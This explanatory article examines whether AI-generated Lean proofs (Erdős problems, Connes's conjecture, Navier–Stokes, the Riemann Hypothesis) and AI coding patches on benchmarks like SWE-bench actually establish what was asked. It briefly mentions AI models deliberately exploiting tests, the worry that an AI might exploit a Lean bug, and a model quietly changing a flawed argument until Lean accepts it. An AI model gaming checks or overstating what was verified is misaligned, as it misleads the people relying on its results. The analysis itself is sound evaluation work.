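*Beyond Compilation* (2026) uses a stricter automated test, which counts a translation as faithful only if it compiles and two language models from different families both accept it. In a random audit, the test agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 91.5% of cases, and when it was wrong, it mostly rejected faithful translations. One AI agent's compilation rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than its pass rate on the full test, and human reviewers confirmed 23.8 of those points as real translation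 errors. Many more of the agent's translations compiled when it received feedback from Lean, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the full test.

As translators improve, the judges' mistakes matter more. For two of the models in *Beyond Compilation*, a follow-up review by other language models found that only 4 of the 54 translations the judges had rejected were wrong. Counting all 54 as errors would have overstated the number of wrong translations more than tenfold.

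### Why there is no overall error rate

These figures describe very different sets of statements. The 14% is for statements that had already passed human review in a research collection. Lin and colleagues report that human reviewers of an earlier Lean dataset found errors in over 80% of a sample of its unsolved problems. That figure is high partly because provers can't solve unprovable statements, so these accumulate among the unsolved problems, while weakened statements tend to end up among the solved ones. *ITPEval* (2026) covers translation from one proof assistant to another, where the source is already precise. Even so, the best of five language models successfully translated only 29.1% of statements on the first try, and dependence on each system's library was the largest measured source of difficulty. That rate is weak evidence of how well models translate from English.

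The studies also use different definitions of error. In one of the problems that Ospanov and colleagues call excessively simplified, the task is to find the distance between the two points where $y=x^2$ meets $x+y=1$. The original Lean version names the coordinates $a,b,c,d$, gives the equations they satisfy, and has $\sqrt{(a-c)^2+(b-d)^2}=\sqrt{10}$ as the goal to prove. The corrected version uses sets of points in the plane and Mathlib's own notion of distance. The original is defective as a benchmark problem because part of the solver's work is already done, but a proof of it still answers the question for someone who wants to know the distance. The 81 excessively simplified statements therefore can't all count as potential false acceptances.

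The number of issues found depends on the method used to find them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' programs certified 13 issues in an early Lean 4 copy of miniF2F, while human readers corrected more than 300 statements in the same benchmark. Human readers also miss issues. The programs certified eight in each of the two corrected versions that Ospanov and colleagues released, including counterexamples to three statements in each. Yet Ospanov and colleagues supply a Lean proof for every corrected problem, and a theorem with a valid proof can't have a counterexample. Either one team is mistaken about those statements, or the teams used different versions of the files or of Lean.

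## Did the AI proofs of famous problems prove what was asked?

To know whether a particular proof answers the question asked, somebody has to compare its formal statement with the original problem, because an error rate for a whole collection doesn't show which entries are wrong. Between late 2025 and November 2026, mathematicians had to make this comparison for AI proofs about two Erdős problems, a conjecture on operator algebras, the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann Hypothesis.

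### Erdős 124: the easier of two problems

Take a few different whole-number bases, each at least 3. For each base, pick a sum of distinct powers of that base (1 counts as a power), and add up your picks. If the bases $d_1,\dots,d_r$ satisfy

$$\frac{1}{d_1-1}+\dots+\frac{1}{d_r-1}\;\ge\;1,$$

can you reach every sufficiently large whole number? The bases 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, because $\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac16=1$.

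Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to prove that the answer is yes, starting from the Lean statement in *Formal Conjectures*. That statement had an unintended extra hypothesis, which weakens the theorem and could have made this a false acceptance. But Aristotle's proof didn't use the hypothesis, so it also proves the theorem without it. Anyone can confirm this by deleting the hypothesis and running Lean again.

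A larger gap came from the problem's history. In 1996, Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Winnie Li had conjectured a harder version. It fixes a cut-off $k\ge1$ and allows only the powers $d^k,d^{k+1},\dots$ of each base, so you can never use 1. It also requires that no number above 1 divides all the bases, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that number.

Allowing 1 makes the problem much easier. List all the powers of all the bases in increasing order, and suppose that the powers before some entry $x$ already let you make every number up to their total. Adding $x$ leaves no gap as long as that total is at least $x-1$. For a base $d$, let $d^m$ be its first power that is at least $x$. The smaller powers of $d$ add up to

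$$1+d+\dots+d^{m-1}=\frac{d^m-1}{d-1}\;\ge\;\frac{x-1}{d-1}.$$

The condition on the bases makes the sum over them at least $x-1$, so you can make every whole number, not only the large ones.

In the 1996 version the same sum starts at $d^k$, so the total can fall short of $x-1$ by a fixed amount. With bases 3, 4 and 7 and $k=1$, the list of powers begins 3, 4, 7, 9, and neither 5 nor 6 is a sum of distinct powers from it. The hard part is ruling out larger gaps further up.

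Alexeev and Aristotle's proof is correct, but it doesn't settle the 1996 conjecture. It isn't clear which version Erdős had in mind when he returned to the problem in later papers, and Bloom's website now lists the two versions separately.

### Erdős 728: working out what Erdős meant

With Erdős 728, the published wording itself was at fault. For small $\varepsilon>0$ and a constant $C>0$, the problem was whether there are infinitely many whole numbers $a,b,n$ with $a,b\ge\varepsilon n$ such that

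$$a!\,b!\ \text{ divides }\ n!\,(a+b-n)!\qquad\text{and}\qquad a+b>n+C\log n .$$

As written, this is trivial. If $b=n$, both products equal $a!\,n!$, and $a+b$ exceeds $n$ by $a$, which is far more than $C\log n$ when $n$ is large.

Erdős died in 1996, so people on Bloom's website had to infer what he meant from the mathematics around the problem. He had shown that if $a!\,b!$ divides $n!$, then $a+b$ exceeds $n$ by at most a constant multiple of $\log n$. The natural question is whether the extra factor $(a+b-n)!$ lets $a+b$ exceed $n$ by more than any given multiple of $\log n$. For that question, $a$ and $b$ have to stay clearly below $n$, so the repaired statement adds the condition $a,b\le(1-\varepsilon)n$, which excludes $b=n$.

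In January 2026, Kevin Barreto used GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, together with Aristotle to produce a Lean proof of the repaired problem. The theorem is that for any constants $0<C_1<C_2$ and $0<\varepsilon<\tfrac12$, infinitely many triples meet the conditions with

$$C_1\log n<a+b-n<C_2\log n .$$

The proof takes $n=2m$, $a=m$ and $b=m+k$. The divisibility condition then becomes that $\binom{m+k}{k}$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$, which one can study prime by prime.

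Because $C_1$ can be as large as you like, the theorem doesn't depend on whether Erdős meant a small $C$ or a large one. Tao judged that the result solved the problem in its intended spirit, which the website's community had reconstructed. This is weaker than saying that the result answers what Erdős asked, but no stronger verdict is available because the original wording is defective and Erdős is no longer alive to clarify it.

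### Connes's rigidity conjecture: a dispute about the wrong thing

Every group has an associated algebra of operators, called its group von Neumann algebra, and very different groups can have the same algebra. Alain Connes conjectured that two groups with the same algebra must be isomorphic if both groups satisfy two conditions. The first is Kazhdan's property (T), a strong form of rigidity. The second is that every element $x$ except the identity has infinitely many conjugates $gxg^{-1}$. A counterexample is a pair of non-isomorphic groups that satisfy both conditions and have the same algebra.

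On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced such a pair as one of ten results from an internal model, each with a Lean proof. Kallel and El Louadi describe the dispute that followed. Within a day, a critique appeared whose author claimed to have traced the whole Lean development and found that the groups fail the condition on conjugates. If that were true, the conjecture wouldn't apply to the groups, so they couldn't refute it. A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted the critique, and other commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. People also doubted the critique's origin, because the institution named on it seemed to exist only as a website and the text looked machine-generated.

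Kallel and El Louadi take no side on the mathematics, but they read the formal statement and found that it includes the condition on conjugates and defines it in the standard way. In their view, the dispute is about whether the lemmas that establish the condition apply to the groups OpenAI used, and an auditor can't settle this by reading the statement.

The critique is probably wrong about the Lean proof. In Lean, you can't apply a lemma to a group until you have proved that the group meets the lemma's conditions, so the kernel has already checked the disputed step. The groups in the Lean proof could fail the condition only if the kernel had accepted a false claim. This is possible, because Lean has had a bug of this kind, but a second, independent kernel also accepted the proof. The critique could still be right about a construction in OpenAI's written paper if it differs from the one in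 Lean.

A mismatch is more likely in the other definitions. OpenAI's statement uses its own definitions of property (T), the algebra, and when two algebras count as the same. Kallel and El Louadi point to one detail in the definition of property (T), which tests a group against Hilbert spaces (the spaces on which the operators act). Lean sorts mathematical objects into levels called universes, and the definition uses only Hilbert spaces from the group's own universe. Because this leaves out some spaces, a group could in principle satisfy the definition without having property (T).

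This restriction is harmless. If a countable group fails property (T), it already fails on a Hilbert space with a countable basis, and every universe contains copies of such spaces. Someone who knows von Neumann algebras and reads Lean needs to check the other definitions in a similar way. OpenAI's files list the review status as "agent-reviewed", so the only recorded comparison between the formal statement and Connes's conjecture came from an AI system.

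The dispute was still open at the end of August 2026. By then at least three independent machine-generated counterexamples from different laboratories were circulating. One correct counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, so the conjecture may be false even if OpenAI's proof has a fault. But each counterexample needs the same comparison of definitions. OpenAI had less difficulty in May with its counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the same day, five mathematicians published a shorter version that they had checked themselves.

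### Navier–Stokes: which question did the prize ask?

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations raised two separate issues. One is whether the theorem answers the question people care about, and the other is whether the Lean proof supports the paper OpenAI published with it.

Charles Fefferman wrote the official problem text for the Clay Mathematics Institute. A solver can win the prize by proving any one of four statements:

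| Alternative | Space | External force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all of three-dimensional space | none | every smooth initial flow stays smooth forever |
| B | periodic (the flow repeats in each direction) | none | the same |
| C | all of three-dimensional space | smooth, chosen by the solver | for some initial flow and force, no smooth solution exists for all time |
| D | periodic | smooth, chosen by the solver | the same |

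According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI's theorem establishes C and D. Many specialists describe the problem as whether a smooth flow can break down with no force acting on it, so for them a breakdown that needs a force answers a different question.

If an unforced flow can break down, then C is true, because the solver can choose a force of zero. But C doesn't imply that an unforced flow can break down, so A and C could both be true, although people often treat them as opposites. OpenAI's theorem is therefore weaker than a proof of unforced breakdown and leaves A and B open. The ENTER.CO article *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes OpenAI as having claimed a solution to part of a Millennium Problem.

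There is a good case for accepting the result anyway. Fefferman included the force deliberately, explaining in the official text that he wanted to give solvers some leeway while keeping the heart of the problem. He also ruled out the obvious cheat of writing down any incompressible flow that blows up and defining the force as whatever makes the equations balance. Such a force would normally blow up too, and the official text requires one that stays smooth for all time, including the moment of breakdown, and fades quickly at large distances and late times.

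The formal statement was also the one already in the public collection, with only cosmetic changes, so OpenAI didn't get to pick an easier theorem. If the intended question is the one Clay posed, the theorem answers it. If it is whether an unforced flow can break down, the theorem doesn't, and no change to the Lean code would help. (OpenAI separately announced a breakdown without any force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids with no viscosity.)

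### When the proof and the paper differ

OpenAI described its Lean files as formalizations of the results in its paper, *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* and found that the Lean proof takes a different route in places, so Lean did not check all of the paper's argument.

Lemma 8.6 is a simple example. It concerns a smooth function $F$ on a two-dimensional torus and an operator $N$, which differentiates in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds the function $N^{-1}F$, which you get by undoing $N$. Write $\|F\|_{C^m}$ for the largest value that $F$ or any of its derivatives up to order $m$ reaches. Then

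$$\text{paper: }\ \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}\qquad\qquad \text{Lean: }\ \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}} .$$

The Lean version is weaker because it needs one more derivative of $F$. The derivative counts come from splitting $F$ into waves with frequencies $k$. Undoing $N$ can multiply a wave by about $|k|$, and taking $m$ derivatives multiplies it by up to $|k|^m$. Controlling $m+4$ derivatives of $F$ makes each wave smaller by a factor of $|k|^{m+4}$, which leaves $|k|^{-3}$. The sum of $|k|^{-3}$ over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies is finite, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses five and sums $|k|^{-4}$.

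The paper's argument for this lemma therefore seems to be fine despite the mismatch. The mismatch doesn't affect the theorem either, since the Lean proof proves it with the weaker estimate.

The other main example is a bound on pressure. To prove that no smooth solution exists, it isn't enough to construct one that breaks down, because a different solution might survive. The paper therefore proves a uniqueness lemma. It takes the difference $w$ between two solutions and shows that it is zero, by looking at $w$ inside a ball of radius about $R$ and letting $R$ grow. One step bounds a term that involves the difference in pressure:

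$$\text{paper: }\ C_T\left(\frac{B_R^{3/2}+B_R^{1/2}}{R}+\frac{B_R^{3/4}}{R^{7/4}}\right)$$

$$\text{Lean: }\ C_T\left(\frac{A_R+1/R}{R}\,\bigl(1+B_R^{1/2}\bigr)+\frac{B_R^{3/4}}{R^{7/4}}\right)$$

Here $B_R$ measures the size of $w$ near the ball, $A_R$ measures how steeply it varies, and $C_T$ doesn't depend on $R$. Bastounis and colleagues traced the difference to the proofs. The paper cites a theorem about certain operators on the space $L^{3/2}$. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about the same operators on $L^2$, but this requires an extra derivative, which is where $A_R$ comes from.

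You can't derive the paper's bound from the Lean one, but they seem to serve the same purpose. Another inequality in the paper bounds $B_R$ in terms of $A_R$. If it makes $B_R$ at most roughly proportional to $A_R$, as the standard inequality for this situation does, then the main term in both bounds is about $A_R^{3/2}/R$.

Neither example shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about its correctness. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true, but they object to inferring from Lean's acceptance of the theorem that the written proof is correct.

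Lean can accept a formal proof even when the informal argument it was meant to formalize is wrong, as a toy example shows. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, was given a bad proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1\ge0$ when $x\ge-1$ and asked to write the argument in Lean. The bad proof factorized the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The model used the correct factorization in its Lean proof, and Lean accepted it.

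This will happen whenever success means only that Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. The model keeps revising until something compiles, so if the original argument has a mistake, the model has to change the argument to succeed. Bastounis and colleagues also have a general theorem on how hard it is to translate mathematical text faithfully, but their examples are convincing without it. They predict that OpenAI's Euler paper has substantial mismatches too, but they base this only on a preliminary look.

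You can ignore Lemma 8.6 if you only want to know whether C is true. But if you want to use the lemma in your own work or learn the method, Lean hasn't checked what you need, and someone should referee the paper in the ordinary way.

In OpenAI's larger release of 722 mathematics papers in October, the gap is sometimes much wider. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, discusses the release in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, he counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive, rather than the conjecture.

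Buzzard points out that OpenAI never claimed otherwise and only said that the code went with the papers. He suspects that some formalizations were unfinished when OpenAI published. Still, a reader who sees a paper accompanied by a Lean file that compiles could easily conclude that Lean had checked the main result. Authors have since retracted three papers from the release because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

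### The Riemann Hypothesis: a statement that was already there

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that no human could read the whole proof. But people could tell what it proved without reading it, because the statement was already in Mathlib.

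The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeta function $\zeta(s)$, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It has "trivial" zeros at $-2,-4,-6$ and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part $\tfrac12$. The Mathlib statement amounts to this:

$$\text{for every complex } s\ne1:\quad \text{if }\ \zeta(s)=0\ \text{ and }\ s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\ \text{ then }\ \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12 .$$

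This is the textbook statement, except that it must exclude $s=1$. The function $\zeta$ has no value there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one.

A week before the announcement, Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any claim that Lean has checked a theorem, particularly if an AI system wrote the code. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after Alpöge's announcement, the communities certified that the proof met all four criteria:

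| Criterion | What the communities relied on |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is correct | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and produced the same exported proof file |
| The code proves that statement | Volunteers wrote a file that imports only Mathlib and isolates the statement, and two independent tools matched it to Alpöge's theorem |
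| The proof is valid | Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the exported proof |

The kernel can't check the first criterion. Buzzard gives the example of a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that states that $a^n+b^n\ne c^n$ for every $n\ge3$ and all natural numbers $a,b,c$. This statement is false, though it looks right. Like the faulty definition of polynomial growth, it fails at 0, because $0^3+0^3=0^3$.

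Mathlib had already defined everything needed to state the Riemann Hypothesis, which is unusual. Buzzard describes a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Problem, that needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. He also describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups from the company Axiom. The relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library, and he hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the key ones carefully. In his view, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A wrong definition of one of the groups would probably have left a group missing from the list and made the theorem false. This is reasonable evidence, but it works only when a small mistake would make the statement false rather than easy to prove.

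Compiling the code can require a lot of hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He declined to make any claim about the code until he had seen it compile.

The third criterion is needed in addition to the first two because Lean's syntax is flexible enough for an author to disguise what a theorem says. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that an author can name any statement `TheRiemannHypothesis`, or redefine the natural numbers so that a different theorem looks like Fermat's. This is why the volunteers compared Alpöge's theorem with a statement in a file that used none of his code.

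For the last criterion, the main worry is that an AI system has found and exploited a bug in Lean. The same bug is unlikely to occur in several checkers that different people wrote in different programming languages. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound. The checks ran on an exported file that contains only the raw proof, in case Alpöge's code included something malicious.

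Outsiders repeated much of this. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The communities' certificate covers only the Riemann Hypothesis. The other theorems extend the result to Dirichlet $L$-functions, relatives of the zeta function that number theorists use to study primes in arithmetic progressions. Rubinstein (2026) displayed all five Lean statements in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and explained why they have the intended meaning. He also ran his own checks and found no errors.

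Both Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to run their checks, but the verdicts came from the compiler and the checkers, not from Claude's opinion of the proof. Rubinstein published his scripts so that other people can run them without Claude.

Of the five cases, this one has the best evidence that the theorem proved is the one people wanted. The mismatch between proof and paper can't arise in the same way, because Alpöge didn't publish a conventional written proof. But without one, nobody can yet explain why the theorem is true. ENTER.CO reported that Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet. Alpöge acknowledged that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups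 confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Rubinstein has begun writing a human-readable account with the help of three AI systems. The second draft is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, none of which it proves outright.

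## When does code pass its tests without being correct?

A Lean proof covers every case of its formal statement. Most software gets a weaker check. Its tests cover only a finite sample of what people want the program to do, so a wrong program can pass them.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give an example from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. The task is to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted the shared elements but then converted them to a set, which doesn't preserve order in Python. The program still passed every HumanEval test for the task. In the standard version of Python, a small set has eight slots and places each whole number by its remainder after division by 8, so {2, 3, 4} happens to come out in order. If both lists are [6, 8, 1], the 8 goes into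 the first slot and the program returns [8, 1, 6].

### How a fault survives testing

Suppose a fault affects a share $e$ of all possible inputs, and a tester draws $n$ inputs at random. Each draw misses the fault with probability $1-e$, so

$$P(\text{the fault survives})=(1-e)^n .$$

If a fault affects one input in a thousand, 100 random tests will miss it with probability 0.90, and 1,000 will miss it with probability 0.37. Reducing that probability to 0.05 takes about 3,000 tests. HumanEval averages 9.6 tests per problem, and that many random tests would miss such a fault 99% of the time.

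Well-chosen tests can do much better than the formula predicts, because real tests aren't random draws. Liu and colleagues expanded HumanEval to an average of 764 tests per problem, then cut that to 16 by keeping tests that reached new parts of the code or caught faulty programs. The smaller suite was about as effective as the larger one.

Real tests can also do much worse, because developers tend to test the part of the program they have just changed. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a task from Django, a framework for building websites. The developers changed `escape()`, which makes text safe to display on a web page, and their tests check only that function's output. A second function, `urlize()`, which turns web addresses into links, needed a matching change, but a patch (a set of edits) without it passes every test. More tests of `escape()` wouldn't help, because they can't trigger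 the fault in `urlize()`.

### Repairs that deleted the feature

Researchers met this problem on a large scale in automatic program repair. The repair systems of the early 2010s took a faulty program and its test suite, tried many small edits, and kept a patch if the program then passed. Three of them, GenProg, RSRepair and AE, had reported impressive results. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran the tests and checked whether the patches removed the faults. They had a test exposing the error in every patch they called incorrect.

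| System | Faults attempted | Reported as fixed | Passed when rerun | Fixed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

For more than half of the reported fixes, no patch had really passed the tests. Some test scripts ignored the program's output and checked only whether it ended with exit code 0, which normally signals success, so a program that quit immediately could satisfy them.

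Most of the patches that passed were wrong too. Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality, for example by removing a block of code or returning early from a function. If a fault lies in a feature that the suite barely tests, removing the feature also removes the failure. Some of these deletions removed critical checks and created security holes. GenProg had no information about what the program was for apart from the tests and, unlike some recent AI models, wasn't deliberately exploiting them.

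Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a system that can only delete functionality. It did at least as well as the other three, with passing patches for 27 faults and correct ones for 3. When the researchers reran GenProg with corrected scripts and with tests that exposed its bad patches, it produced no patches. The better tests eliminated the false acceptances, but GenProg still found no correct repairs, possibly because the edits it could try included few of them.

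Code written by language models later showed a milder version of the same pattern. To add tests to HumanEval, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT for difficult inputs, altered those automatically to get many more, and took the expected results from a reference solution. The largest drop in pass rate among 26 models was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it on the expanded set. Some of HumanEval's own reference solutions were also wrong.

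### Re-testing accepted patches

HumanEval problems fit in a single function, while the benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 larger tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue (a bug report or change request) that the developers have since resolved. An AI system receives the issue and the old code and must write a patch. The benchmark then runs the tests that the developers submitted with their own fix. Some of these tests must fail before the patch and pass after it, while others must pass both times. The developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, not to separate good patches from bad ones in general.

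Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, retested 877 passing patches from three coding agents. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's test files, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. These are clear false acceptances that the benchmark could have caught with existing tests.

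Wang and colleagues then had a language model write tests on which a patch and the developers' fix behave differently. They found such a test for 260 patches (29.6%), of which 215 had passed all the developers' tests. A difference isn't always an error, because the developers' fix may include choices that nobody asked for. The team inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. They also say that many issues are underspecified, and if an issue is vague enough, nobody can tell which behaviour is right.

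If the 77 patches are typical, about 74 of the 260 are wrong. Adding the 23 that only the developers' tests caught gives an error rate of about 11%, which lowers the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points. If all the uncertain patches were wrong too, the rate would be about 31%. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) prefer to report the raw counts in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of 33 studies, because the overall estimate depends on how the team chose its sample.

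*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher rate. The team used GPT-5 to write extra tests in two stages. The first stage targets code that is relevant to the developers' fix but not reached by any test. In the second, the model writes subtly flawed versions of the fix that pass the benchmark's tests, then writes tests to catch them. The team ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

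Yu and colleagues call all 2,184 patches incorrect, which goes beyond their evidence. They did inspect the new tests for all 500 tasks, and corrected tests for 53 tasks that required incidental details of the developers' fix. They also classified the errors in 100 of the rejected patches, finding faulty logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35. But even their opening example is debatable. It is a Django issue with a request for a new way to pass a database password to another program. The developers' fix first converts the password to text. Twenty-five patches don't, so they fail a new test in which the password is a number. Whether those patches are wrong depends on whether a password can be a number, and Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't cover this.

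An earlier set of extra tests, called UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. Changing the extra tests therefore raises the measured rate of false acceptance from 1% to 20%, so the rate depends on the tests as well as the agents. Harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, scores fell by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

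### Wrong results from scientific code

Two of the patches that Wang and colleagues judged wrong were for libraries that scientists use. The first is SymPy, which does symbolic algebra and geometry. A user had reported that SymPy refused to create the point (1, 2) when automatic evaluation was off, with an error that imaginary coordinates weren't allowed. SymPy checks whether each coordinate has an imaginary part. With evaluation off, it leaves that part as an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true even when its value is zero. The developers' fix explicitly checks whether the expression is zero. An agent's patch instead skips the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation is off.

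The unwanted message disappears and the benchmark's tests pass. But SymPy now also accepts the point $(i,1)$, where $i^2=-1$. The usual formula gives its distance from the origin as

$$\sqrt{(i-0)^2+(1-0)^2}=\sqrt{-1+1}=0,$$

so two different points are no distance apart. Someone whose program produced such a point by mistake would get no warning, only a wrong number at some later step.

The second library is scikit-learn, a machine learning library. Its OPTICS method, which finds clusters in data, crashed when the user gave a certain setting as a fraction between 0 and 1. The agent's patch passes the tests, but the method still fails for some fractions, now with a different error. This fault is less dangerous because the user sees an error.

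Research code is especially hard to test because people often write it to find a number that nobody knows yet. They can test it on simple cases with known answers, or compare it with an earlier version. But if the earlier version is faulty, the comparison can lock in the fault. Wu and colleagues describe this problem for automatically generated tests that take their expected results from a faulty program.

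### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, may reject a patch even if it does what the issue asks. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had four active maintainers of three projects review 296 patches by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The reviewers weren't told which patches came from an AI system.

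The reviewers also saw 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, though the projects had accepted them all at the time. Disagreement on this scale isn't unusual. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on 62%. To allow for disagreement among reviewers, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores on average, and the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the passing patches.

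The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Poor style makes a patch harder to maintain but doesn't change what the program computes, so the rejections don't mean that half of the passing patches are wrong. Only the first two reasons show a false acceptance if the question is whether the program now works. All three do if the question is whether the project could use the patch as it stands, and the test suite is a much poorer proxy for that.

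METR qualifies this result by noting that the agents had no chance to revise their patches after a reviewer's comments, as a human contributor normally would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

### Tests that reject correct code

METR's study used 31 failing patches to check for false rejections. The patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers would have accepted a failing patch for only one of them. With so few issues, the true share could still be close to 20%.

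OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a much worse picture of the same benchmark. The company audited 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require implementation details that a correct patch doesn't need. In 18.8%, they check for functions that the task description doesn't mention.

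One task is to make better use of type information in the diagrams produced by pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers created for their own fix. The name does not appear in the task description, so a correct patch that calls the function something else fails before any test of its behaviour can run. Another task involves a SymPy function that solves equations of the form $x^n\equiv a \pmod p$. The description covers one bug, a missing solution at $x=0$, but the developers fixed three bugs at once and the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed because of the other two.

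OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that were difficult for a model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But if the reviewers were right, at least 82 tasks are flawed, which is 16% of the benchmark before counting any flaws in the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't choose. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts the share of flawed tasks at 5% to 10%, which therefore looks too low.

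Overly strict tests can also let a model pass because it remembers the original fix from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentions that Django had added this parameter at about that time. A correct patch from someone who didn't know the name would fail.

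*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why OpenAI retracted its recommendation that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, working five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agents' review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Most of the other broken tasks have tests that are too strict, or descriptions that mislead the model or omit something the tests require.

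The best score on SWE-bench Pro is 80.3%, so models can pass some of the broken tasks. Even on the lower count of broken tasks, at least 7.7% of all tasks must be both broken and passed. A pass on one of these could mean that the tests accepted an incomplete fix, or that the model guessed or remembered a requirement it wasn't given.

The studies partly disagree about which error is more common because they start from different samples. Wang et al. and Yu et al. started with patches that had passed, so they could find only false acceptances. OpenAI's first audit started with tasks that a model often failed, where false rejections are more common, just as unprovable statements are more common among unsolved theorems.

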